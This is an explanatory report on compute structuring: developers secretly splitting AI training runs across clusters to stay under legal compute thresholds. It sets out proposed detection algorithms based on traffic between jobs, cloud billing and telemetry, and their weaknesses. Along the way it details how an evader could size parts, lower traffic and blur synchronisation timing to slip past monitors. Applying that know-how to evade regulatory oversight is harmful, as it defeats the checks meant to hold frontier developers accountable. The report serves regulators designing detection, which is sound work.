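# Detecting AI training split across several clusters by measuring the data they exchange and adding up their compute

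## Splitting a training run to stay under a compute threshold

Several governments regulate AI models according to how much computation went into training them. A developer who wants to escape such a rule can divide one training run among several groups of computers, perhaps rented under different names or from different companies, so that no single part appears large enough for the rule to apply. Researchers call this compute structuring. One proposed remedy is for a monitor, which could be a cloud company, a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, to look for jobs that run at the same time, check whether they exchange a lot of data, and add up the computation of those that do. Whether this can work depends on how training compute adds up, how separate machines train one model together, and what the owner of the machines can observe from outside.

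### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that chips perform in training a model. The unit is the operation (OP) or floating-point operation (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second.

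A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the chips make a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. For transformers, the design behind most large language models, the two passes together take about six operations per parameter, a figure that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, take from earlier work on scaling. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the usual estimate:

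C ≈ 6 × N × D_tokens

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D_tokens the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. (Some models send each token through only part of the network. For those, N is the number of parameters that each token actually meets.)

An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but no real run keeps its chips fully busy. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes a ByteDance run that achieved about 40% of the theoretical speed when running normally. At 40%, the example's total compute would require about 35,000 H100s for 100 days, roughly the length Seferis and Fist assume for a frontier training run.

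*The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives several practical reasons why legislators like training compute as a trigger for regulation. More compute tends to mean a more capable model, and nobody can train a large model without it. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply, and others can check it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, because large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars. But the article acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for danger and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given capability requires. It therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for adjusting it.

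### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the current lines, at 10^25 operations. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has that figure. Above it the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which puts the model in the class that carries systemic risk. The figure is for cumulative training compute. It is also not the only way into the class, since the European Commission can designate a model on other criteria, and a developer who stays under 10^25 is therefore not certain to be left alone. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)

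The threshold may change, because the Commission has the power to amend it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models above 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. By hiding a run, a developer could avoid the duties set out in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue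 must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, treats the law as still at the start of its implementation and counts the choice of which companies it should cover among the most important decisions.

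Other states have followed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its compute threshold is also 10^26, according to a summary by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

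The United States has no federal compute threshold. Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills now before Congress, none of which has become law. The level of any federal threshold is already in dispute. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the former White House adviser's objection that 10^25 is about a hundred times below the compute used to train the leading models, which he puts near 10^27.

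If Sacks is roughly right about that, splitting is much more practical for a developer whose run exceeds the EU's threshold by a factor of two or ten than for one whose run is far larger. A run of 10^27 operations would need at least a hundred parts to keep each one within the threshold.

### How separate machines train one model

A node is one computer, usually with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes with fast connections between them so they can work on one job. Large training runs divide their work across a cluster in several ways at once. The most important way for splitting a run is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train on different portions of the data.

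One step goes as follows. All K copies begin with identical parameters, θ. Each copy takes its own small batch of data and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows in which direction, and how strongly, to adjust it. The copies then synchronise: they send one another their gradients and take the average,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

and every copy makes the same adjustment, in the simplest version θ − ηg, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The copies are now identical again and can start on the next batch. Patel and colleagues describe this lock-step routine as the normal way to train large language models, and in 2024 they counted GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the models trained with it. Synchronisation comes at the end of every batch, and the data moves in large bursts.

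The proposal to link jobs by their traffic depends on this exchange. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so at two bytes per entry, one full gradient for the trillion-parameter model above is two terabytes. If half the copies are in one cluster and half in another, roughly that much data has to cross between the clusters at each step. An observer who cannot read the data can still measure how much passes and when. Low-communication training, in which copies synchronise rarely or compress what they send, reduces this traffic, and much of the later argument is about how far.

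Developers also divide the model itself, putting different layers or pieces of layers on different chips, because a model this large does not fit on one. This requires more frequent communication, since the chips have to exchange intermediate results during every forward and backward pass. Someone splitting a run between two clusters would therefore normally keep each copy of the model within a single cluster.

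### Compute structuring

Splitting a training run to stay under a compute threshold is called structuring, a term from banking regulation. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 to deposit may pay in $9,000 twice to avoid the report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares this to AI developers disguising their computing jobs, and Seferis and Fist develop the comparison into a classification with three forms.

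In sequential splitting, the parts run one after another. The first job trains the model and saves the partly trained parameters, then a second job, under another account or with another provider, loads them and continues training. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest form of splitting, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

In parallel splitting, the parts run at the same time. Each account or provider hosts some of the copies of the model in a data-parallel run, and the copies synchronise between accounts or providers.

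The remaining form is masking, in which the developer disguises a training job as other work. The developer might add fake internet traffic so that the job resembles inference (running a finished model to answer users), or might imitate the computing pattern of a weather forecast or a physics simulation. A developer could combine masking with either kind of splitting.

From here on, this report deals with parallel splitting, which is faster than running the parts in sequence. In the running example, two parts of 6 × 10^25 operations are enough to keep each part below California's threshold of 10^26. Staying below the EU's 10^25 takes thirteen parts of about 9 × 10^24 operations, each needing around 2,700 H100s for 100 days. Thirteen clusters of that size working together finish in 100 days, while a single cluster running the parts in sequence would take 1,300 days, or about three and a half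 years. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a new model within 18 months at most, and they regard a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have moved on. Sequential splitting is therefore too slow for a developer who has only small clusters, but parallel splitting can work if the clusters can keep communicating.

None of this changes how much compute went into the model, so it need not change a developer's obligations under a law that counts compute per model. It does change what other people can find out. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that recent training methods make parallel splitting much more feasible than it was, but they are uncertain how likely developers are to attempt it.

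### What a cloud provider already records

Many developers rent their clusters from providers that keep records for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the available data into five kinds and assessed whether providers already collect each kind and whether a customer could falsify it.

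| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, bandwidth between nodes | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
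| Job contents | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

Billing data is the most robust source in the table. Multiplying the number of chips by hours and peak speed gives an upper limit on the customer's compute, whatever the job was. For the example run, the limit is about 3 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure, because the chips were busy only 40% of the time. Readings from the nodes would narrow the gap. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting.

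The customer row is the weakest, which is a problem because someone splitting a run across accounts would begin by opening them under different names. Heim and colleagues therefore want strict know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider must verify who its customer is, and they cite the deeper investigations that banks make of high-risk clients. Their plan for the United States built on checks of foreign customers that Executive Order 14110 had set in motion, but that order has since been revoked.

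To detect parallel splitting, the important measurement is the traffic entering and leaving each cluster, because the two halves of a split run exchange data between clusters. Bandwidth between the nodes of one cluster shows how a job communicates internally. Seferis and Fist include incoming and outgoing traffic in the data that providers already collect to monitor their equipment. A provider that hosts both halves could compare the two clusters' records. If different providers host the halves, each has a record of only its own end of the connection, and somebody has to combine the two records.

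Several of the largest AI companies own their data centres or have exclusive arrangements with the firms that do. Heim and colleagues argue that the same duties should apply when a company supplies its own compute.

### Open multi-site training and community-run training

Developers have good reasons to train one model at several sites, so data passing between distant clusters is not in itself a sign of evasion. The main reason is that enough electricity is very hard to obtain in one place. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well above 100 megawatts, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. They name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, although the distances between the sites are not public. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards training across multiple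 campuses.

Kryś and colleagues call training distributed when one organisation coordinates computers that are far apart. A concealed split is technically the same, with copies of the model synchronising in the same way and the same sort of traffic flowing between sites. A developer that splits training openly acknowledges a single run and can state its total compute, while one that conceals the split presents the parts as unrelated jobs. A monitor that detects the traffic has grounds for adding the parts together, but it must compare the sum with what the developer declared before alleging anything.

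They use the term decentralised training only for runs in which volunteers or other outside contributors supply the computers and no central body is in control. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about ten billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the ordinary internet with contributors on different continents. By their account, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025, so the term mostly describes an aim. The scale was also modest. By the 6ND estimate, a ten-billion-parameter model would have to train on nearly 170 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold. But decentralised training would pose a different problem for a regulator than concealed splitting does. The contributors may be open about what they are doing, and the monitor could link every part and add up the total correctly, yet still find no single developer responsible for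 it.

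## The case for watching traffic between jobs and adding up their compute

Seferis and Fist presented a detailed method for detecting training secretly split across clusters at a workshop of the AI conference ICML in 2025, and published it in the proceedings of another AI conference, AAAI, in March 2026. Kryś and colleagues, who think work on monitoring is moving too slowly, refer readers to it for concrete proposals. Under this method, a monitor first sorts jobs by size to find those that could be part of a large training run. It then looks for groups of these jobs that might belong together, adds up each group's compute, and refers the customer for inspection if the total is too high.

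The paper is an argument and contains no experiments. Its conclusion, that detection is "likely feasible", depends on five assumptions, which Seferis and Fist label A1 to A5.

### The five assumptions

A1 is that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run, because the equipment is so expensive to build and operate. Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But someone splitting a run only needs several providers that can each host a part, and far more companies can do that. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking of companies that rent out AI chips, rated 84 of them and tracked 209. Seferis and Fist say that the precise number of providers is not significant.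 That is true of their algorithms, but collecting the records becomes harder as the number of providers grows.

A2 is that providers can record the billing, cluster and node data described earlier without reading the customer's code or data. If a regulator needed to know more, the chips could certify facts about a job while keeping its contents private. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI hardware would take two to four years.

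A3 is that providers can run a KYC scheme, and A4 is that they can report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names. Both ideas are older than the algorithms. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers share information to identify anyone splitting compute purchases among them, and warned that shell companies could hide the buyer's identity. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that reporting is only partly in place. They regard the obstacles as political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate, and suggest that providers might begin voluntarily.

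A5 concerns the developer, who is supposed to want the finished model within about 18 months. The assumption draws on Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, who calculated when it stops being worthwhile to train for longer. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and the compute that a dollar buys grows at a yearly rate g. If the run starts at time S, the compute it can use by the deadline is proportional to

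e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting improves the hardware but leaves less time to use it. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g years. With g = 0.281, their estimate for hardware progress alone, this is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait. Including them raises g to 0.822 and shortens the best run to 1.2 years. Epoch AI repeated the second calculation with newer data in 2025 and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

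Compared with these figures, 18 months is a generous allowance for the evader. Sevilla and colleagues add that their model doesn't fit developers who rent a small share of the available chips, because those developers do better to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. Anyone splitting a run across cloud accounts is renting, and a monitor can notice a short run on many chips more easily than a long run on few. But the calculation assumes that the developer is competing to have the best model of the day. A developer who wants one particular capability and doesn't mind being years behind has much less reason to hurry.

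### Sorting single jobs

Algorithm 1 gives each job one of three labels.

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is. If the customer declares that it is training, the job gets the label "training" and the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise the provider works out three quantities: the job's total compute at the chips' theoretical speed, its rate in operations per second (the total divided by the duration), and the bandwidth between its nodes.
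3. The provider compares these with the thresholds C, R and B. If all three quantities reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

Seferis and Fist would rather the sorting lead to an unnecessary inspection than miss a training run, which they consider much worse. They also argue that a developer can't disguise a training job from this kind of test by adding fake activity, because that cannot reduce the compute, rate or bandwidth that the training itself needs.

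*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. This overstates the problem for Algorithm 1, which labels jobs by their size rather than by what they look like. But a "potentially training" label only leads to an inspection, and the inspector still has to recognise training.

Seferis and Fist use C for two different numbers. In the final test, C is the legal threshold, which they take to be the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, the figure California now uses. For the sorting in Algorithm 1, they suggest 10^24, a hundred times lower. If the sorting also used 10^26, every part of a well-planned split would fall below it, and the parts might be dropped before anyone compared them. With a cut-off of 10^24, a developer would need more than a hundred parts to get a 10^26-operation run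 past the compute test.

They say that R and B need no such discount, because rates and bandwidths do not add up across jobs. That is true of jobs that run one after another, but two linked jobs running at the same time have twice the rate of one, and Algorithm 2 adds their rates together. This error matters little, because a job needs to reach only one of the thresholds to go forward for comparison.

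### Combining jobs

Algorithm 2 takes a customer's identifier and a list of that customer's running and scheduled jobs. It goes through every time interval between the earliest start and the latest finish. In each interval, it gathers the jobs that Algorithm 1 flagged as possible training and applies three tests.

- **Sequential jobs.** It takes each set of jobs that follow one another, adds up their compute, and divides the sum by their combined duration to get a rate. If the sum reaches C or the rate reaches R, the customer goes for inspection.
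- **Parallel jobs.** It takes each set of jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than D with each other. It adds up their compute and applies the same two limits.
- **Mixtures.** It combines the two kinds and applies the limits again. This would cover, for example, five linked jobs that run for four months and hand over to another five.

A customer who passes every test in every interval is labeled "benign". Any other customer is labeled "to-be-inspected", which is not a finding that the customer broke a rule.

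The sequential test requires no evidence that the jobs are related, apart from their common customer. A laboratory that runs unrelated experiments back to back will eventually reach 10^26 operations and trigger an inspection. D prevents this kind of false alarm for parallel jobs. A company may have dozens of large jobs running at once, and without D the monitor would have to treat them all as one.

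### Setting the thresholds

Legislation sets C, at least in the final test. B should match the speed of the best connections between AI chips. Algorithm 2 lists B among its constants, but none of its tests uses B directly, so B matters only in sorting single jobs, and it may not exclude many of them. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) compares the cost of rented clusters and assumes that they all end up with similarly fast internal networks. If a provider counts the bandwidth the hardware could carry rather than what the job uses, almost anyone who rents a modern AI cluster may reach B.

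To set D, Seferis and Fist multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates expected during training, then reduce the result by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. They give no figure. The trillion-parameter model in the running example has a two-terabyte gradient. If its 20 trillion training tokens came in batches of 20 million, training would involve a million updates and about two million terabytes of data. Reducing this by three orders of magnitude gives a D of 2,000 terabytes, and reducing it by four gives 200.

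The choice between those two values matters a lot. Low-communication methods that cut traffic by a factor of 500 would still leave 4,000 terabytes, only twice the higher value. The lower value leaves a wider margin, but over 100 days it is just two terabytes a day, and a customer would reach that innocently by copying a model of this size from one cluster to another every day. Seferis and Fist also define D as an amount of data without saying over what period to count it, so two harmless jobs that exchange a little every day will pass any fixed total if they run for long enough.

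R should be low enough that nobody can train a frontier model in less than three to four years without exceeding it. Taking 3.5 years, which is 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, and a run at the legal line of 10^26 operations gives

R = 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 operations per second

or roughly 900 H100-equivalents at peak speed. Because R is proportional to the size of the run, it changes a great deal with what one counts as a frontier model.

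| Size of run that should take 3.5 years | R (operations per second) | H100-equivalents at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | 9 × 10^16 | about 90 |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 9 × 10^17 | about 900 |
| 10^27 (Sacks's figure for leading models) | 9 × 10^18 | about 9,000 |

Heim and colleagues justified a rate threshold by pointing out that a developer who trains part of a model with one provider and then moves to the next may never reach the total that triggers a report, but has to compute at a suspiciously high rate the whole time. The other rate threshold in American policy was about 110 times the R calculated here for 10^26. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

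### Ten jobs, worked through

Suppose a developer rents ten clusters for eight months, each with 600 H100-equivalents. Eight months is about 2.1 × 10^7 seconds, so at peak speed each job comes to

600 × 10^15 × 2.1 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^25 operations

This is about an eighth of California's threshold. Each job runs at 6 × 10^17 operations per second, which is also below R. A monitor that only checked each job separately against the legal threshold would have no reason to act.

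Algorithm 1 nevertheless labels all ten "potentially training" because each exceeds 10^24. Algorithm 2 then checks the traffic between them. If the jobs exchange more than D, it adds up their compute to get 1.25 × 10^26, which is over the legal threshold, and the customer is referred for inspection. The monitor needs to find only one connection, because two linked jobs have a combined rate of 1.2 × 10^18, which already exceeds R. If it finds none, Algorithm 2 labels all ten jobs benign.

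### How much work the rate threshold does

With R at about 900 H100-equivalents, many splits fail before anyone measures the traffic between clusters, because each part still exceeds R. If the 35,000 H100s in the running example were divided between two clusters, each would have nineteen times R. Even in the thirteen-part split, each part would have three times R. The developer would need 39 parts to keep each one under R and still finish in 100 days.

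The exchange test therefore matters only for parts smaller than about 900 H100-equivalents. This is a strength of the method because it forces the developer to manage many small parts that all have to communicate. But it also requires inspecting a great many ordinary customers.

Nine hundred H100s is no longer a lot of computing power. Nanos and colleagues write that highly valued startups now commonly have thousands of the newer Blackwell chips running around the clock. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) says that clusters built after 2024 need at least 1,000 H100-equivalents to be included in its database, which was 1% of the largest cluster at the end of 2024. *GPU Clusters* lists over 500 facilities, including some older ones below that minimum, and estimates that these make up only 10–20% of the world's total cluster performance as of March 2025.

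The total supply of chips gives a rough upper limit on the number of inspections. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google has about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. That puts the total at around 20 million, enough for 22,000 simultaneous jobs of 900 each. Real jobs vary in size and many chips are busy with inference, so fewer jobs would exceed R, but there could easily be thousands. Only a few companies can finance a whole frontier training run, which is why Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, but many more customers would exceed R.

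A regulator could raise R to spare them. At 9,000 H100-equivalents, the value for a run of 10^27, far fewer customers would exceed it. But then the exchange test would have to catch parts ten times larger, and a developer would need far fewer parts to build a run of 10^26. A regulator that wants to carry out fewer inspections therefore has to rely more on the monitor's traffic measurements.

### The algorithm as written

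The threat that Seferis and Fist describe involves several accounts, possibly with several providers, but Algorithm 2 takes only one customer's jobs as input. If the ten clusters in the example belong to ten shell companies, the algorithm runs ten times, on one job each, and finds nothing. KYC is supposed to prevent this by revealing the common owner, but traffic is useful because it can connect two jobs even when the customer names don't. Applying the parallel test to all the large jobs in the pool, whoever the customer is, could fix this. That should be manageable for jobs at a single provider, a case Heim and colleagues consider relatively straightforward. Across providers, it requires the shared reports of A4.

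The list of jobs also omits finished jobs, whose compute has already gone into the model. It covers only jobs that are running or booked, so a developer could keep the visible total low by replacing five linked jobs with five new ones every few months. Keeping finished jobs on file would solve this.

Testing every subset of jobs is also impractical, because ten jobs have 1,023 possible subsets and fifty have about 10^15. The monitor can find the same groups much faster by linking any two jobs that exchange more than D. Fifty jobs have only 1,225 pairs to check. The monitor then starts at any job, follows the links until it can reach no more, and counts the jobs it reached as one group. It repeats this until every job belongs to a group. Smaller subsets need no separate check against C, because if a whole group's compute is below C, so is that of every part of it. The monitor needs to check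 the rate only when a job in the group starts or stops.

The algorithm doesn't specify whether all the jobs in a group must exchange data with each other or whether a chain of links is enough. Following chains catches more, including layouts described by Kryś and colleagues in which all the copies of a model synchronise through a single server rather than directly. A monitor could connect those copies through the server if the server were one of its points, but Algorithm 1 would probably discard it as non-training, because averaging numbers takes very little computing. If such servers were included, one busy storage service could join hundreds of unrelated customers into a single group.

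Even without a central server, the traffic between pairs can be misleading. Suppose K parts need to average a gradient of size S. In one common arrangement, the parts form a ring and each sends 2(K − 1)/K × S to its neighbour per synchronisation. In another, every part exchanges a small slice with every other part. Each part sends the same total as in the ring, but any one pair exchanges only 4S/K, counting both directions. With ten parts, that is 0.4 × S per pair, compared with 1.8 × S between neighbours in the ring. With a hundred parts, the difference is about fiftyfold. A monitor that compares each pair's traffic with D can therefore miss a group whose members each send and receive as much as they would in a ring. Adding up each job's traffic with all the other large jobs would fix this.

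Finally, the algorithm uses peak compute, which overstates what a job actually does. At 40% of peak speed, the ten jobs in the example perform a total of 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold, so the algorithm sends the developer for inspection even though the developer is below the threshold. At that efficiency, a developer would need fourteen parts, each under R, to train with 10^26 operations in eight months. The same correction applies to R. At 40% of peak speed, 900 H100s would need almost nine years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the monitor could raise R to around 2,250 H100s and still impose a delay of 3.5 years on anyone who did no better than 40%.

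The peak itself depends on the number format. The University of Tübingen's *H100* specification lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision for calculations that can skip zeros, and half that for ordinary ones. The 8-bit figures are twice as high. A provider that doesn't know which format the customer uses can be wrong by another factor of two.

These are mostly faults in how Seferis and Fist wrote the procedure down, and a regulator could correct them without giving up the idea. But a working version would have to compare jobs belonging to different customers, keep records after jobs end, and include some machines that do hardly any computing.

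### Why the traffic should stay visible

Seferis and Fist claim that Algorithm 2 works against parallel splitting unless the parts "can train almost independently". This is easy to believe for ordinary data-parallel training, which requires a full exchange after every batch. Low-communication training is the harder case, but they give several reasons to think a split would still be detectable.

Seferis and Fist argue that for a frontier model, even a thousandfold reduction in traffic leaves a large and detectable amount of data. In the trillion-parameter illustration, it leaves 2,000 terabytes, or an average of nearly two gigabits per second for 100 days. They also say that a training job should normally exchange nothing with the outside world, so any outside traffic from a job that resembles training is suspicious. This is too strict, because training can involve outside traffic for other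 reasons. Nanos and colleagues count moving large datasets and saved copies of models among the substantial costs of training in the cloud, and companies that openly train across several sites constantly exchange data between them. Seferis and Fist do not supply the measurements needed to tell whether a threshold can separate these uses from a training run split across clusters with current methods.

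Timing is another clue, because copies that synchronise after a fixed number of steps send their data at regular intervals, which a monitor can look for. But the developer controls the schedule. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could stretch each exchange over several training steps to blur the pattern.

Seferis and Fist also doubt that low-communication training works at the necessary scale. The experiments they cite trained models of 100 million to one billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each, which they put at three orders of magnitude below the state of the art. This is a reason to think developers could not yet split a frontier run this way, but it becomes weaker as larger runs succeed, and INTELLECT-1 already had ten billion parameters.

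They concede that D would have nothing to detect if the parts of a model could train with almost no exchange. In their example, a developer separately trains "experts", sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens, and joins them into one model at the end. They note that researchers have reported doing this, though only far below frontier scale. The problem would be worse, they write, if a developer could use a hundred parts that were each a hundred times smaller, and regulators might then need chips that certify their own computations.

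Progress in algorithms weakens the method more gradually. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year, and they recommend revising the thresholds regularly. After two years, what once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25, and a single job just under R could do that in less than five months at peak speed. The developer would still be behind the frontier, which is what Seferis and Fist mean by "effectively safe", but a capability that is dangerous in itself remains dangerous even when other companies have better models.

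### How many developers could attempt it

Another argument is economic and doesn't depend on the details of any algorithm. Heim and colleagues observe that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last. If legislators set the threshold slightly above the compute used to train today's models, anyone hiding a next-generation run would have to spread it over more than ten providers, each with a lot of spare capacity, without attracting attention.

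In 2025, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, extended this to training across many sites. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that fears of losing track of such runs were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that can supply enough compute for a frontier model, even when the compute is in several places. A government could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute from them and could share that information. A secret network of smaller sites would also be hard to build, because it would need expensive chips, scarce land and large amounts of new fibre-optic cable between the sites.

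The argument is strongest for the largest runs. The ten-job example is much smaller, at 35 million chip-hours, which would cost $70 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. Few organisations can spend that much on one model, but more than a dozen can, and none of them would have to own a data centre or lay any cable. They could rent 600 chips at a time from the kind of companies that SemiAnalysis ranks. Having few possible suspects still helps the monitor, because it can investigate a doubtful link by asking who could have paid for it.

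Both Transformer and Epoch AI suggest that compute may not stay concentrated. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the ordinary internet staying far behind the frontier. Transformer is more concerned about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This needs fewer updates between chips than the initial training on text, so developers can spread it over distant sites more easily and without large new cables. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in Transformer's article that the field did not yet understand this kind of training well. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's compute, more of that compute can come from clusters that exchange relatively little data.

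## The case for tracking chips and inspecting sites instead

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers a developer who wants to hide a training run and buys chips instead of renting them, then spreads them over many small sites connected by the ordinary internet. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Rahman thinks watching internet traffic would achieve almost nothing, whereas Seferis and Fist expect it to expose a split run. Rahman thinks governments should instead track chips, register small clusters, protect informants and inspect suspicious sites.

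### What Rahman modelled

Rahman built a simulator that estimates how well a model trains when its copies are at separate sites joined by slow connections. The scenario is deliberately hard for the developer. A regulator requires owners to register all but very small clusters and searches for hidden ones using satellite images, heat and power readings, traffic monitoring and physical inspections. Each of the developer's sites has to stay below the registration limit and use a consumer internet connection.

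The modelled runs nevertheless exceed all the legal thresholds. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for one at California's threshold of 10^26. A run above 10^25 operations needs less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, while the average American home connection downloads at 310 and uploads at 57.

These costs assume that the developer can wait about two years. Rahman gets that limit from Sevilla and colleagues' 1/g formula, but includes investment growth in g, along with hardware and software progress. At today's rates the limit is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow hardware progress to 6% a year, software progress to 50% and investment growth to 3%. As continuous rates these add up to 0.49 a year, which gives a limit of 740 days. A treaty that slows the whole field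 gives an evader more time, because a slow run takes longer to become obsolete. This also weakens Seferis and Fist's view that a three-year delay is "effectively safe", because that view depends on everyone else advancing in the meantime.

Rahman writes that a six-month run could also pass the thresholds. But it would need at least four times as much hardware as the cheapest two-year run, which would put the EU figure above $120 million.

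### Why internet traffic gives little away

Encryption hides the contents of most internet traffic. An outside observer can see how much data moves, when, and between which addresses, but not whether the data is model updates or home videos. Flows of tens of megabits per second are common, so volume alone does not identify a training site.

The comparison with a household makes evasion look slightly easier than it is, because it uses what a home connection can carry, and few households upload at close to full speed day and night. Rahman replies that a developer can vary the timing and routing of the data enough to avoid an obvious pattern. Even if a regulator found one site, it might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger run.

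A threshold on total data does not help much either. At 40 megabits per second, a site would exchange about 320 terabytes in 740 days. That is well below 2,000 terabytes, the higher of the two earlier illustrative values for D. It is above the lower value of 200 terabytes, but D applies to pairs of jobs, and a site may divide its traffic among many other sites.

Rahman judges that traffic monitoring would fail because the data volumes are small and the traffic is encrypted, but did not test a detector and calls for more research on whether any method could work.

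### Registering very small clusters

The registration limit in the simulator comes from a draft treaty by other MIRI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

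Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because of how long such a cluster would take to train a forbidden model. At 8-bit precision and half the theoretical speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. They write that clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

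The two-year figure is for one cluster working alone. If owners link small clusters to perform one job, the draft counts them as a single large cluster. But this rule is hard to enforce, as MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). An inspector who found one of the sites would see a cluster of permitted size, and its owner could deny that it was linked to any others.

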